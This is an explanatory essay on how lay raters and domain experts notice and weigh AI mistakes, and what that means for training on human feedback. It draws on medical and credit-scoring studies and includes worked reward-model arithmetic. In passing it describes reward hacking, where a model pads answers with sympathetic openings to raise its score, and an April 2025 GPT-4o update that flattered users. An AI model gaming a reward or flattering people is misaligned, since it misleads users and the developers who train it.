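# How lay people and experts judge AI mistakes, and what that means for training on human feedback

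## How people's judgments train a model, and who the raters are

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on people's judgments of their answers. A developer shows raters, also called annotators or labelers in research papers, two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. After collecting a large number of these choices from many people, the developer trains the model to be more likely to write the kinds of answers they chose. Because the model learns from these choices, mistakes that raters overlook or forgive tend to remain after training, and mistakes that raters resent tend to become rarer, even if they do little harm. It therefore matters to developers how people judge AI mistakes, and whether people with professional training in a subject judge them differently from everyone else.

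Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) to give a feverish toddler who weighs 10 kilograms. Answer A opens with sympathy and reassurance that fevers at this age are common and usually pass, then recommends 300 milligrams every four hours. Answer B is three short lines: 100 to 150 milligrams per dose, at least four hours between doses, and no more than four doses in 24 hours. B is correct, because the usual dose is 10 to 15 milligrams per kilogram. A's dose is twice the upper limit, and repeating it can damage a child's liver.

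A paediatrician divides 300 by 10, gets 30, and rejects A. A rater who has never worked out a child's dose wouldn't know to do this, and could reasonably pick A because it comforts a worried parent while the other reply reads like a medicine label. If most raters do the same, training makes the model warmer without correcting the dose, or makes the wrong dose more likely.

### From comparisons to a trained model

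Developers collect comparisons because they have no formula for a good answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, presents preference data as a proxy for something nobody can write down precisely enough for a computer to optimize. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces the technique to 2017 work on game playing and robotics, which researchers extended to text summarization in 2020 and then to general instruction-following.

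Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the method into four steps:

1. Raters compare possible answers to a prompt and rank them by some criterion, such as helpfulness or harmfulness.
2. Where several raters judged the same answers, the developer pools their votes, for instance by majority.
3. The developer fits a reward model to the results. This is a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which predicts how well raters would like that answer.
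4. The developer trains the language model against the reward model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

People take part only in step 1. By step 4, the reward model is scoring answers no rater has seen, so it can only extrapolate from the raters' choices it was trained on.

Step 3 usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores. Write r_A and r_B for the rewards of the two answers. Then

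P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_B − r_A)))

If the reward model scores the warm answer 2 and the correct one 1, then r_B − r_A is −1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e), or about 0.27. The model predicts that about 27 raters in 100 would choose the answer with the correct dose.

To fit the reward model, the developer uses the same formula to work back from the raters' choices to the scores. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes this as maximizing the likelihood of those choices. For each comparison, the developer computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If a rater picks B and the model gave that choice a probability of 0.27, the penalty is about 1.3. If the two scores were swapped, the penalty would be about 0.3. The fitting procedure then adjusts the reward model to make the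 total penalty over all comparisons as small as it can. If 27 out of 100 raters chose B, a gap of one point in A's favour is almost exactly the best fit for this pair.

Only the gap between the scores matters, so 12 and 11 would give the same prediction as 2 and 1. The formula has no term for harm, so choosing B because A could poison a child counts the same as choosing B because it was shorter. The lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, from the RLHF Book, makes a related criticism that a reward model has to combine helpfulness, honesty and much else into a single number, while the preferences behind that number change with framing and even during the labeling.

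Step 4 also risks what researchers call reward hacking, in which the language model learns to produce whatever happens to accompany high scores. If sympathetic openings appeared often enough in winning answers, the model could raise its reward just by adding them. New comparisons can help correct this. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, in which the developer works from a fixed set of comparisons, from online RLHF, in which raters keep judging new answers during training. Good comparisons are expensive in both cases, which is one reason developers don't have a paediatrician judge the answers to every question about children.

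Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons but skips steps 3 and 4. It trains the language model directly to raise the probability of the answer that raters chose relative to the one they rejected. It needs no separate reward model, but it depends just as heavily on the raters' choices.

### Who does the rating

Anthropic still uses crowd workers, who take on short tasks through an online platform, for its Claude models. The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a technical report that accompanies the release) lists their work as preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behavior). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the same model, confirms that the model's reinforcement learning used preference data.

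People who use a product also rate it, often without thinking of it as rating. According to Anthropic's summary, chats that a user has rated with a thumbs button may be used for training. OpenAI lists users as a source of human feedback for RLHF, along with AI trainers, its own employees and red teamers, who attack a model to find its faults. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), the company also trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, but business customers are excluded by default.

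Users' votes can feed quite directly into the reward used to train a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model using an added reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fueled their anger, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable responses. The new signal was one of several changes in the update, so it was not solely responsible, but the company thought it had probably made the problem worse.

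Since then AI companies have shifted their spending towards professionals. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains why. Chatbots trained on ordinary ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much real work, except programming, where a computer can check whether code runs. Financial analysis and advertising copy have no such test, so AI companies began paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work. Mercor, which recruits these professionals and has had OpenAI and Anthropic as clients, says about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week. By October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

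The developers' own documents also suggest a shift toward experts. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 260 physicians in 60 countries had reviewed over 700,000 example answers by June 2026. They look for missing context, overconfidence and failures to send someone to a doctor, and their comments become rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria for scoring an answer. Those rubrics are mainly used to measure models, so the figure is not a count of votes used to train a reward model. Similarly, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions "experienced professionals" who created data that represents real knowledge work, but creating examples is a different job from comparing answers. Neither OpenAI's summary nor Anthropic's gives the proportions of experts and lay people in the rater pool, meaning all the people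 whose judgments go into one training set, so it is hard to tell how much preference data itself has shifted.

Some of the judges are now AI models. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long document describing the values and behavior it wants from the model. Claude uses it to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses like those that raters produce in step 1. Developers also have models score answers against a rubric, an approach Gehrmann calls popular. In both cases people still make judgments, but they make them earlier. A physician who writes the criterion "states the dose per kilogram correctly" has in effect judged every answer that a model later scores against it, and answer A fails that criterion no matter how kind it is. If nobody writes the criterion, the AI judge has to detect a dosing error without it.

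### Lay raters and domain experts

A lay rater is someone without training in the subject of the answer being judged. A domain expert has professional training in that subject, as the paediatrician does for the paracetamol question. Neither definition depends on how much the rater knows about AI.

Both terms describe a person in relation to a question, so the same person can be a domain expert on one question and a lay rater on another. The paediatrician, for example, is a lay rater on tax law. Katya, a pseudonymous worker in the report on 凤凰网, had been a journalist and content marketer before an advertisement for copywriting work led her to Mercor. On her first project she wrote sample questions, ideal answers and the criteria for judging them. After the client cancelled it, Mercor moved her to chatbot conversations with real users, many of whom seemed to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practising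 their English. She scored how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. She was a domain expert on advertising copy but a lay rater on whether the chatbot was teaching English well, which is a question for a language teacher. A pool of "professionals" can therefore produce many lay judgments, depending on who gets which task.

### What goes into one vote

When a rater chooses between A and B, a single click combines several reactions. The first is detection, or whether the rater notices that the dose is wrong. If the rater misses the error, it doesn't affect the choice. Another is severity, or how bad the rater thinks a noticed mistake is. One person may regard the doubled dose as a slip that any parent would catch by reading the packet, while another may see it as grounds for rejecting the answer whatever its other merits.

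Raters may also judge the same dose differently when it is attributed to a nurse rather than a chatbot, even though its effect on the child would be the same. Separately, A's sympathetic tone and B's curt one can sway raters whether or not they have noticed the dose.

Two raters who both choose A leave identical votes on record, but their reasons may call for different remedies. If one missed the error, a dosing table on the screen would probably change that rater's vote. If the other saw the error but decided that a frightened parent needed kindness more, the table would make no difference, and the developer would have to change the instructions or decide that this rater's priorities should not settle the matter.

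### Measuring agreement

Developers often check their raters by measuring inter-rater agreement, or how often different people give the same judgment of the same answers. The raw percentage overstates how reliable the raters are, because people who guess also agree some of the time. Suppose two raters sort 100 answers into safe and unsafe, each marks 80 as safe, and they agree on 84. If they had sorted at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 68, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, the standard statistic for two raters, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

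On this scale, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and negative values mean less agreement than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups of raters. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings and scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. For numerical scores, researchers often report an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or from noise. An intraclass correlation of 1 means that the raters' scores match, and 0 means that knowing which answer was scored doesn't help predict the score.

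These statistics measure how much raters agree, not whether they are right. If a hundred people all miss the doubled dose, they agree completely and are all wrong. Gehrmann found a similar problem when he asked AI judges whether summaries were faithful to the articles they summarized. Two of the judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same verdict 89% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the human raters who had labeled the data. Yet the AI judges he tested matched the human labels on only about 70 to 74% of summaries, and an older model trained for this one task matched those labels more closely. He thinks the two models were responding to similar features of the text. Low agreement can mean that the raters were careless or, as Coyne points out, that they represent a population that disagrees.

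Raters can also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two RLHF datasets in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* and found that this inconsistency was skewed in particular directions, so adding more raters would not simply average it out. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

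## Whether a rater notices the mistake

The share of raters who notice a mistake can decide which answer wins. Suppose everyone who spots the doubled paracetamol dose in A votes for B, the curt but correct answer, while 80% of those who miss it vote for A because it is kinder. If d is the share of raters who spot the error, A's share of the votes is 0.8 × (1 − d). A gets 72% of the votes when one rater in ten spots the error, and the two answers tie when 37.5% do.

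Much of the gap between lay raters and domain experts seems to come from whether they notice a mistake, before they weigh it against other faults. When a rater prefers an answer that contains an error, the preference doesn't show whether they missed the error or forgave it, so the most useful studies here ask people directly whether an answer is accurate.

### Lay readers and wrong medical answers

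Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, collected 150 patient questions, with doctors' replies, from the telemedicine site HealthTap. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answer the same questions. Four physicians from Stanford and UCSF then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, answering yes, no or maybe. The researchers classed an answer as high-accuracy if no physician said no and at most two said maybe, and 56% of the answers passed. The other 44%, the low-accuracy group, included answers that the physicians only doubted as well as answers they rejected.

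The researchers picked 30 answers from the doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones, and ran three experiments with about 100 lay people each. Each participant read ten questions, each with one answer. When asked to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, participants were right about half the time, about what they would get by chance. They rated their confidence close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

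A new group then rated the answers without any information about who wrote them. They imagined that they were the patient and said whether each answer was valid, how far they trusted it and whether they would act on it:

| Lay rating | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
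| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Physicians had sorted the AI answers into high-accuracy and low-accuracy groups. Lay participants rated the high-accuracy answers above the doctors' answers on validity, trust and completeness, and rated the low-accuracy ones about the same as the doctors'. They called 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, and 87% of the low-accuracy ones. They were also about as willing to follow the low-accuracy answers as any others, with no statistically significant differences in willingness.

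One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor on HealthTap said no, explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, and described the drainage tube that treats it. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Its reply looks sensibly cautious to someone without medical training.

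In the third experiment, participants saw a label that named a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI as the source. The labels changed few of the ratings, and a doctor's name did not detectably raise trust in the low-accuracy answers. (Physicians who knew the source, by contrast, marked AI answers down.)

GPT-3 is long out of date, and current models would get far more of these questions right. But the finding is about the readers, and Shekar and colleagues expect it to hold whenever newer models are wrong. A bigger weakness is that the participants had nothing at stake. A person who has the condition may know more about it and read more carefully.

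*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a much smaller study. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered the same 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical advice. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written which. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT highest on accuracy and completeness, while the lay people liked all three about equally. Lay people also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. However, the two groups filled in different questionnaires. The lay people rated how trustworthy, understandable and actionable the answers were but were not asked about accuracy, so the study is weak evidence that they missed errors.

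Denecke and Gabarron (2026) got a more encouraging result in *But it sounded confident*. They showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot exchanges about chest pain, rashes, headaches with visual disturbance, heartburn and feverish children. The researchers classed the advice in five of the exchanges as inaccurate. In 58% of responses to those five, participants disagreed that the advice was accurate. They agreed in 23% and were neutral in the rest. They accepted the accurate advice about 75% of the time. The share who rejected a piece of inaccurate advice ranged from 42%, for chest pain and for headache, to 77% for heartburn.

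The study's design may explain why these participants were better at noticing mistakes than the readers of GPT-3's answers. The researchers chose complaints that they assumed anyone would understand, whereas the HealthTap questions included one about how cannabis interacts with two blood pressure drugs and a pacemaker. Each participant also saw two accurate answers and one inaccurate answer about every complaint, which made the inaccurate one easier to spot. A rater making a preference comparison can also compare answers, but with only two it is harder to tell which one is wrong. No clinician checked which advice was inaccurate, so some of the apparent misses might be reasonable disagreements. Even so, 36% of participants accepted the bad advice about a headache with visual disturbance, which can be an emergency.

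### Errors that need no special knowledge

Lack of training can't be the whole explanation, because lay raters also let through errors that almost anyone could catch. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) took 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each. The answers differed in length, the number and seriousness of factual errors, and the quality of the English. One seriously wrong answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", an invented combination of flute-playing and yoga.

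The researchers had 377 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compare the versions in pairs, and 20 people they called experts judged a sample of 200 pairs. The experts qualified by having a master's degree from an English-speaking country and did not need training in the subjects of the questions, so they were closer to well-educated lay raters than to domain experts.

Wu and Aji turned the votes into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If one answer leads another by D points, its expected score against it is

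1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as half. This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use, on a different scale. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 0.64.

When asked about accuracy alone, the crowd workers rated short correct answers 963 and short answers with several major errors 955. Those ratings predict a score of 0.51 for the correct answer against the one with errors, practically a tie. The experts' ratings were 1040 and 787, which predict a score of 0.81. Since the question was only about accuracy, the crowd workers weren't weighing the errors against warmth or detail, so they either missed the errors or didn't look for them.

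The experts may have looked more carefully. They spent about two minutes on each comparison, while the crowd workers could submit after 20 seconds. The study can't separate the effect of time from that of education or motivation, and the experts rated few comparisons. It is also from 2023, and developers have since moved much of their spending to professionals. But developers may see little benefit from hiring people with degrees if those people spend only 20 seconds on each comparison.

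### Cues that stand in for accuracy

A rater who doesn't check the facts still has to choose, and will go by whatever is easy to see. The overall ratings in Wu and Aji's study show how much some of these visible features counted. In this table the answers are about 100 words long unless marked otherwise:

| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
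| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct facts, grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

The crowd workers rated a long answer full of major errors above a short correct one. Under the Elo formula, the wrong answer's expected score against the correct one is 0.58 with the crowd and 0.31 with the experts. Longer answers usually contain more information, so length is a reasonable thing to go by unless the extra detail is wrong. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that AI answers tend to be longer than physicians' and that patients often appreciated the extra detail.

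Fluency also affected the ratings. Among crowd workers, grammatical mistakes lowered an answer's score by 76 points and several major factual errors lowered it by 66. Among experts, the drops were 54 and 270 points. Smooth writing may also have helped GPT-3 against the HealthTap doctors, whose replies often read like hurried notes. Lay readers rated the AI answers easier to understand, at about 4.5 out of 5 against 4.0 for the doctors', although the two sets of answers did not differ significantly in length or in a standard readability score.

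In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, tentative wording made little difference to whether people would follow a chatbot's advice, partly because they thought the chatbot sounded confident however it was worded. The survey didn't vary tone and accuracy independently, so it could have missed a modest effect. If the result is correct, training a model to hedge its doubtful answers may do little to help raters notice its mistakes.

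Physicians are less easily impressed by length. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared replies from ChatGPT-3.5 and a hospital drug information service in Hannover to 70 real questions that doctors and other staff had sent to the service. The chatbot's answers had a median length of 186 words, and the service's had a median of 77. Three physicians preferred the service's shorter answers in 97% to 100% of cases. They could almost always tell which answers came from the chatbot, so dislike of AI may explain part of their preference.

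### What experts look for

The chatbot in Hannover described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. It also described tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, as a sedative, and warned that it might interact with an opioid. Both statements are grammatical, plausible and in the right tone, and a reader who doesn't know the drugs has nothing to check them against.

Even people who know the subject differ in how often they notice mistakes. The three physicians had one, four and 23 years of experience, and found factual errors in 46%, 33% and 56% of the chatbot's answers respectively. The most experienced found the most, but with only one physician at each level, the differences could reflect the individuals rather than their experience. They agreed very closely on which answer was better (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94), but much less on whether an answer contained an error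 (0.49). Their votes would therefore have looked almost identical in a training set, even though they disagreed about which answers contained errors.

The most detailed account of what experts notice comes from scientists at NASA's Langley Research Center. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had two scientists ask an AI system 68 questions about papers they had written. The team built a list of error types from the scientists' comments. Ten other scientists, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, then tested the list on questions about their own papers and explained their reactions aloud as they read the answers.

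The final list has 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations (invented facts or sources), incomplete answers, misread questions, failures to combine several papers, formatting problems and technical failures. Only some of these involve a false statement that a fact-checker could identify. When a scientist asked how manufacturers make diffractive optics (components that bend light by diffraction), the system described their properties and uses. "None of it's wrong," the scientist said. "But it's not the question that was asked."

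Another scientist asked about the benefits of a safety device during "nominal operation". The AI system answered without recognizing that the device only engages in a crash, which isn't nominal operation. In a third case, the AI system correctly listed four measurements engineers had made of a microphone but left out the calibration settings, which a specialist needs to interpret the results. A lay rater could check every sentence of that answer against the paper and find nothing wrong.

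Even people who know a lot about AI miss such things. While building the list, the team compared the scientists' comments with those of a model developer who had read the same answers. Of 49 descriptions of the answers' faults and merits, 20 came from both sides, 15 from the scientists alone and 14 from the developer alone. In one answer about testing a microphone array, the developer, who was a lay rater on that subject, noticed missing detail, while the scientist also noticed that the answer had muddled the order of the tests.

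The scientists also tried to make the system fail. One wrote questions with an easy part and a hard part to find the limits of its understanding, and another wrote deliberately misleading questions. All ten found places where the system had misinterpreted a paper, and eight found answers that missed the main point. The system ran on Mixtral, a small model far behind current ones, so these counts are weak evidence of how often a modern chatbot makes such errors, but better evidence of what a specialist looks for.

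### When errors become rarer and subtler

Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but it isn't clear whether this widens the gap between lay raters and experts. It might, because if raters catch the obvious errors and training removes them, a larger share of the remaining errors will take special knowledge to see. Lay raters can reject advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day, but they may all miss a drug dose that is wrong only for patients with poor kidney function.

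The gap can also narrow when an error is subtle, because at some point experts stop penalizing it too. In Wu and Aji's overall ratings, several major errors lowered an answer's score by 204 more points among experts than among crowd workers, while one minor error lowered it by only 8 more. When raters judged accuracy alone, the minor error lowered the score by 90 points among experts and 30 among crowd workers. So the experts may have noticed it and decided it didn't matter much to the answer as a whole. The ratings are too noisy to be sure, and these experts were not specialists in the subjects.

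As dangerous errors become rarer, even experts' votes provide very little information about those that remain. Suppose one answer in 100 contains a dangerous error, and lay raters catch a quarter of these errors while experts catch three quarters. In 10,000 answers, lay raters would catch 25 errors and experts 75. If the model improves until only one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, lay raters would catch two or three and experts seven or eight. Experts would still catch three times as many, but from a much smaller total. These figures assume that raters stay equally alert, which seems optimistic when nearly everything they read is fine.

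In Afolabi and colleagues' study of 2025 models, the five physicians made 450 judgments about whether an answer contained an invented fact, and said yes once. The models may hardly ever have invented anything, or the physicians may have missed some inventions. We can't tell which, because the researchers hadn't planted any errors. A clearer test would insert known errors into a strong model's answers, show them to lay people and specialists, and count how many errors each group found.

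### What helps raters notice

Raters sometimes notice more mistakes when asked a more specific question. Before the NASA scientists received a checklist based on the error list, only one of the ten noticed invented details in citations, after spotting a mistake in their own name. With the checklist, eight found such details according to the study's tally, although its text names only five. The scientists found few additional misinterpretations with the checklist, because they had already noticed those without it. It helped most with errors they could recognize but hadn't thought to look for.

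A prompt to consider accuracy helped the crowd workers much less. They still rated seriously wrong answers about as highly as correct ones. Their prompt was a single general question, while the scientists' checklist named particular faults. The scientists also knew their own papers. A checklist can remind a rater to check a child's dose, but it doesn't tell them what the correct dose is.

A rater who doesn't know the subject needs something to check the answer against. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments in which people judged whether AI-written sentences were factually correct, with varying amounts of help from an AI assistant. Search results and selected evidence helped people without making them rely too much on the assistant. Adding the assistant's verdict and confidence score led them to defer to the assistant even when it was wrong. The researchers got the highest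 accuracy by using confidence to decide how to combine people's ratings with the AI's. This worked best when people had seen only the evidence.

Explanations carry a similar risk. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023) reported that people were overconfident in their wrong judgments.

Showing the case for and against a claim side by side made people less likely to follow a wrong explanation, but it also made them less accurate when an ordinary explanation would have been right. People given retrieved evidence did worse when the search missed the relevant passages.

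A model's mistakes can mislead domain experts too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's advice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer about 35% of the time.

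Citations made physicians more willing to accept the model's advice, whether or not it was right. Physicians who had started out wrong adopted correct advice 34% of the time without a citation and 77% of the time with one. Those who had started out right resisted wrong advice 92% of the time without a citation and only 35% of the time with one. The cited and uncited advice may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole difference. Attaching a source to an answer also doesn't show the rater what the source says. A rater who can see "10 to 15 milligrams per kilogram" can divide answer A's 300 milligrams by the toddler's 10 kilograms and compare, while a link at the end of the answer might only make the dose look official.

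## How much a mistake counts once it is noticed

Raters who notice the doubled paracetamol dose in answer A can still disagree about whether it outweighs the kindness. The clearest evidence of how people weigh a mistake comes from surveys that describe one, so that nobody can miss it, and ask how often they would tolerate it or who deserves the blame. In these surveys lay people are often stricter than physicians, even though they miss more medical errors when they have to spot the errors themselves.

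### How many misses people will accept

In spring 2025 Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden. It described three tasks: deciding which patients with chest pain to refer, doing the same for sore throats, and spotting heart attacks on an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). For each task the questionnaire stated how well people do it now and asked how many cases an AI system could acceptably miss or refer unnecessarily. These were the answers for chest pain:

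| Out of 100 patients of each kind | Nurse today | Physicians' demand of AI | Public's demand of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies referred | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| Other patients referred unnecessarily | 66 | 50 | 50 |

Physicians wanted AI to catch 95% of real emergencies (its sensitivity), while the public wanted it to catch 100%. Both groups accepted a system that correctly left alone 50% of other patients (its specificity). They also wanted AI to beat the human standard on the other two tasks.

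Only 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied, or about 225 and 155 people. The public's figure of 100 is presumably a median, because an average of 100 would require every respondent to rule out any miss. If so, at least half of the public respondents ruled out any miss, or about 78 of the 500 people who received the questionnaire (16%). We don't know what the people who didn't reply would have said. The survey is good evidence that many people who care enough to reply want no misses at all. It is weaker evidence for the size of the gap between physicians and the public, since different kinds of people may have replied in each group. Random samples are still better than volunteers from online panels, which *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* says earlier studies often used.

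Physicians can be just as demanding when no AI is involved. Most of the Dutch family doctors in *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* would accept a missed-diagnosis rate of 0.1% to 1% for acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. The estimated miss rate at the time was 0.5% to 5%. So part of the Swedish physicians' strictness may come from how doctors think about heart attacks, whether a person or an AI makes the diagnosis.

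The University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, a summary of the Swedish survey, attributes the gap to different ways of weighing a missed case against an unnecessary work-up. The prostate cancer interviews in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* are consistent with this. Physicians talked about error rates and false positives much more than patients did, and worried that AI systems favor sensitivity at the expense of specificity. Fear of a heart attack may also raise the public's demands. But the Swedish public also cared about false alarms, since it wanted as large a cut in unnecessary referrals as the physicians did.

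### Turning a demand into a cost

A simple rule connects these preferences to decisions. Suppose a patient has probability p of having an emergency. Referring the patient risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false alarm. Sending the patient home risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × C_miss. Referral is the cheaper choice when

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

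If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The threshold applies to one patient's risk. The share of emergencies missed also depends on how well the system tells sick patients from healthy ones, so a 5% threshold doesn't mean that 5% of emergencies are missed.

If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the risk threshold for referral is 1 / (k + 1), which stays above zero for any finite k. Even when k is a million, the rule still means sending home a patient whose risk is one in two million, and among enough such patients somebody will be having a heart attack. Demanding zero misses therefore requires an infinite k, meaning that no number of unnecessary referrals could outweigh one missed emergency. Arvidsson points out in the University of Gothenburg summary that an AI system that never misses a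 serious disease is easy to build, because it can call everyone sick.

The Swedish respondents didn't have to make this choice, because they could ask for fewer misses and fewer false alarms at once. Changing the threshold alone can't reduce both. The public's combination of 100% sensitivity and 50% specificity requires a system that clears half of the healthy patients and never clears a sick one.

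With a system that falls short of this, people do have to choose. Take 1,000 patients with chest pain and assume that 100 have an emergency:

| Policy | Emergencies missed | Unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 16 | 594 |
| AI that just meets the physicians' demand | 5 | 450 |
| Refer everyone | 0 | 900 |

The AI system misses fewer emergencies and makes fewer unnecessary referrals than the nurse, so we can rank it higher without deciding how much worse one error is than the other. Referring everyone instead would catch five more emergencies but add 450 unnecessary referrals, or 90 for each extra emergency caught. A person who prefers this must think a missed emergency is more than 90 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients had an emergency, referring everyone would catch one more emergency and add 490 unnecessary referrals. Refusing to accept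 any misses therefore leads to far more unnecessary referrals per extra emergency caught when emergencies are rare, which is hard to see from a question about 100 emergencies.

By the same arithmetic, raters who agree on all the facts could still prefer different answers. For example, someone might describe a headache with visual disturbance to a chatbot. One answer sends them to hospital immediately, and the other suggests rest and a doctor's appointment if the headache continues. Two raters both put the chance of something dangerous at 3%. The rater who considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm prefers the calmer answer, while the one who considers it 99 times as bad prefers the answer that sends the person to hospital. If lay raters vote the way the Swedish public answered, training on their votes would produce a model that sends more people to hospital. This is a guess, since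 nobody in the survey compared chatbot answers.

### What people expect of algorithms

Lay people are also strict about mistakes well outside medicine. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) reports a representative survey of 3,086 people in Germany. Interviewers asked them, for example, how many of 100 people who can't pay their debts the credit agency Schufa would wrongly rate as solvent, and how many such mistakes would be acceptable. Similar questions covered predictions about which offenders would commit another crime, which applicants suited a job and which insurance customers lived healthily. People guessed that the algorithms got about 20% to 30% of cases wrong, and were willing to accept 5% to 7%.

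To compare these guesses with the algorithms' accuracy, the researchers converted them to a standard measure, the probability that an algorithm ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who pays. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending, scores 0.68, and 61% of respondents clearly overestimated it. Schufa reports a score of 0.81 for its own credit scoring. The average guess was 0.80, but 45.5% of respondents clearly overestimated the score and 33% clearly underestimated it.

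People accept similar error rates for mistakes with very different consequences. They accepted roughly the same rate for denying someone a phone contract as for releasing an offender who commits another crime, though the second mistake is more serious. Staff at a Copenhagen radiology department gave a similar figure in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, accepting 6.8% errors from a low-risk AI tool for knee osteoarthritis. Perhaps people asked for a percentage pick a small number that sounds careful, without working out what it implies. About 21 in 1,000 Germans default on credit in a year. At the error rates people accepted on average, an algorithm would catch 20 of those 21 and wrongly flag 58 people who would have paid, so about three quarters of the people it flagged would be creditworthy.

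Answers varied somewhat with personal circumstances. People who had been unemployed in the past ten years were more willing to let an algorithm wrongly judge an applicant suitable for a job, a mistake that might benefit them. People with higher incomes accepted fewer errors in credit scoring. These associations were small, but they suggest that groups of lay raters could weigh the same mistake differently because it would affect them differently.

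People will accept trade-offs when a survey makes them choose between options that differ in several ways at once. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, the options were medical visits. AI that performed better than a specialist raised the chance of choosing a visit by about 33 percentage points, while having a clinician involved raised it by 18 points.

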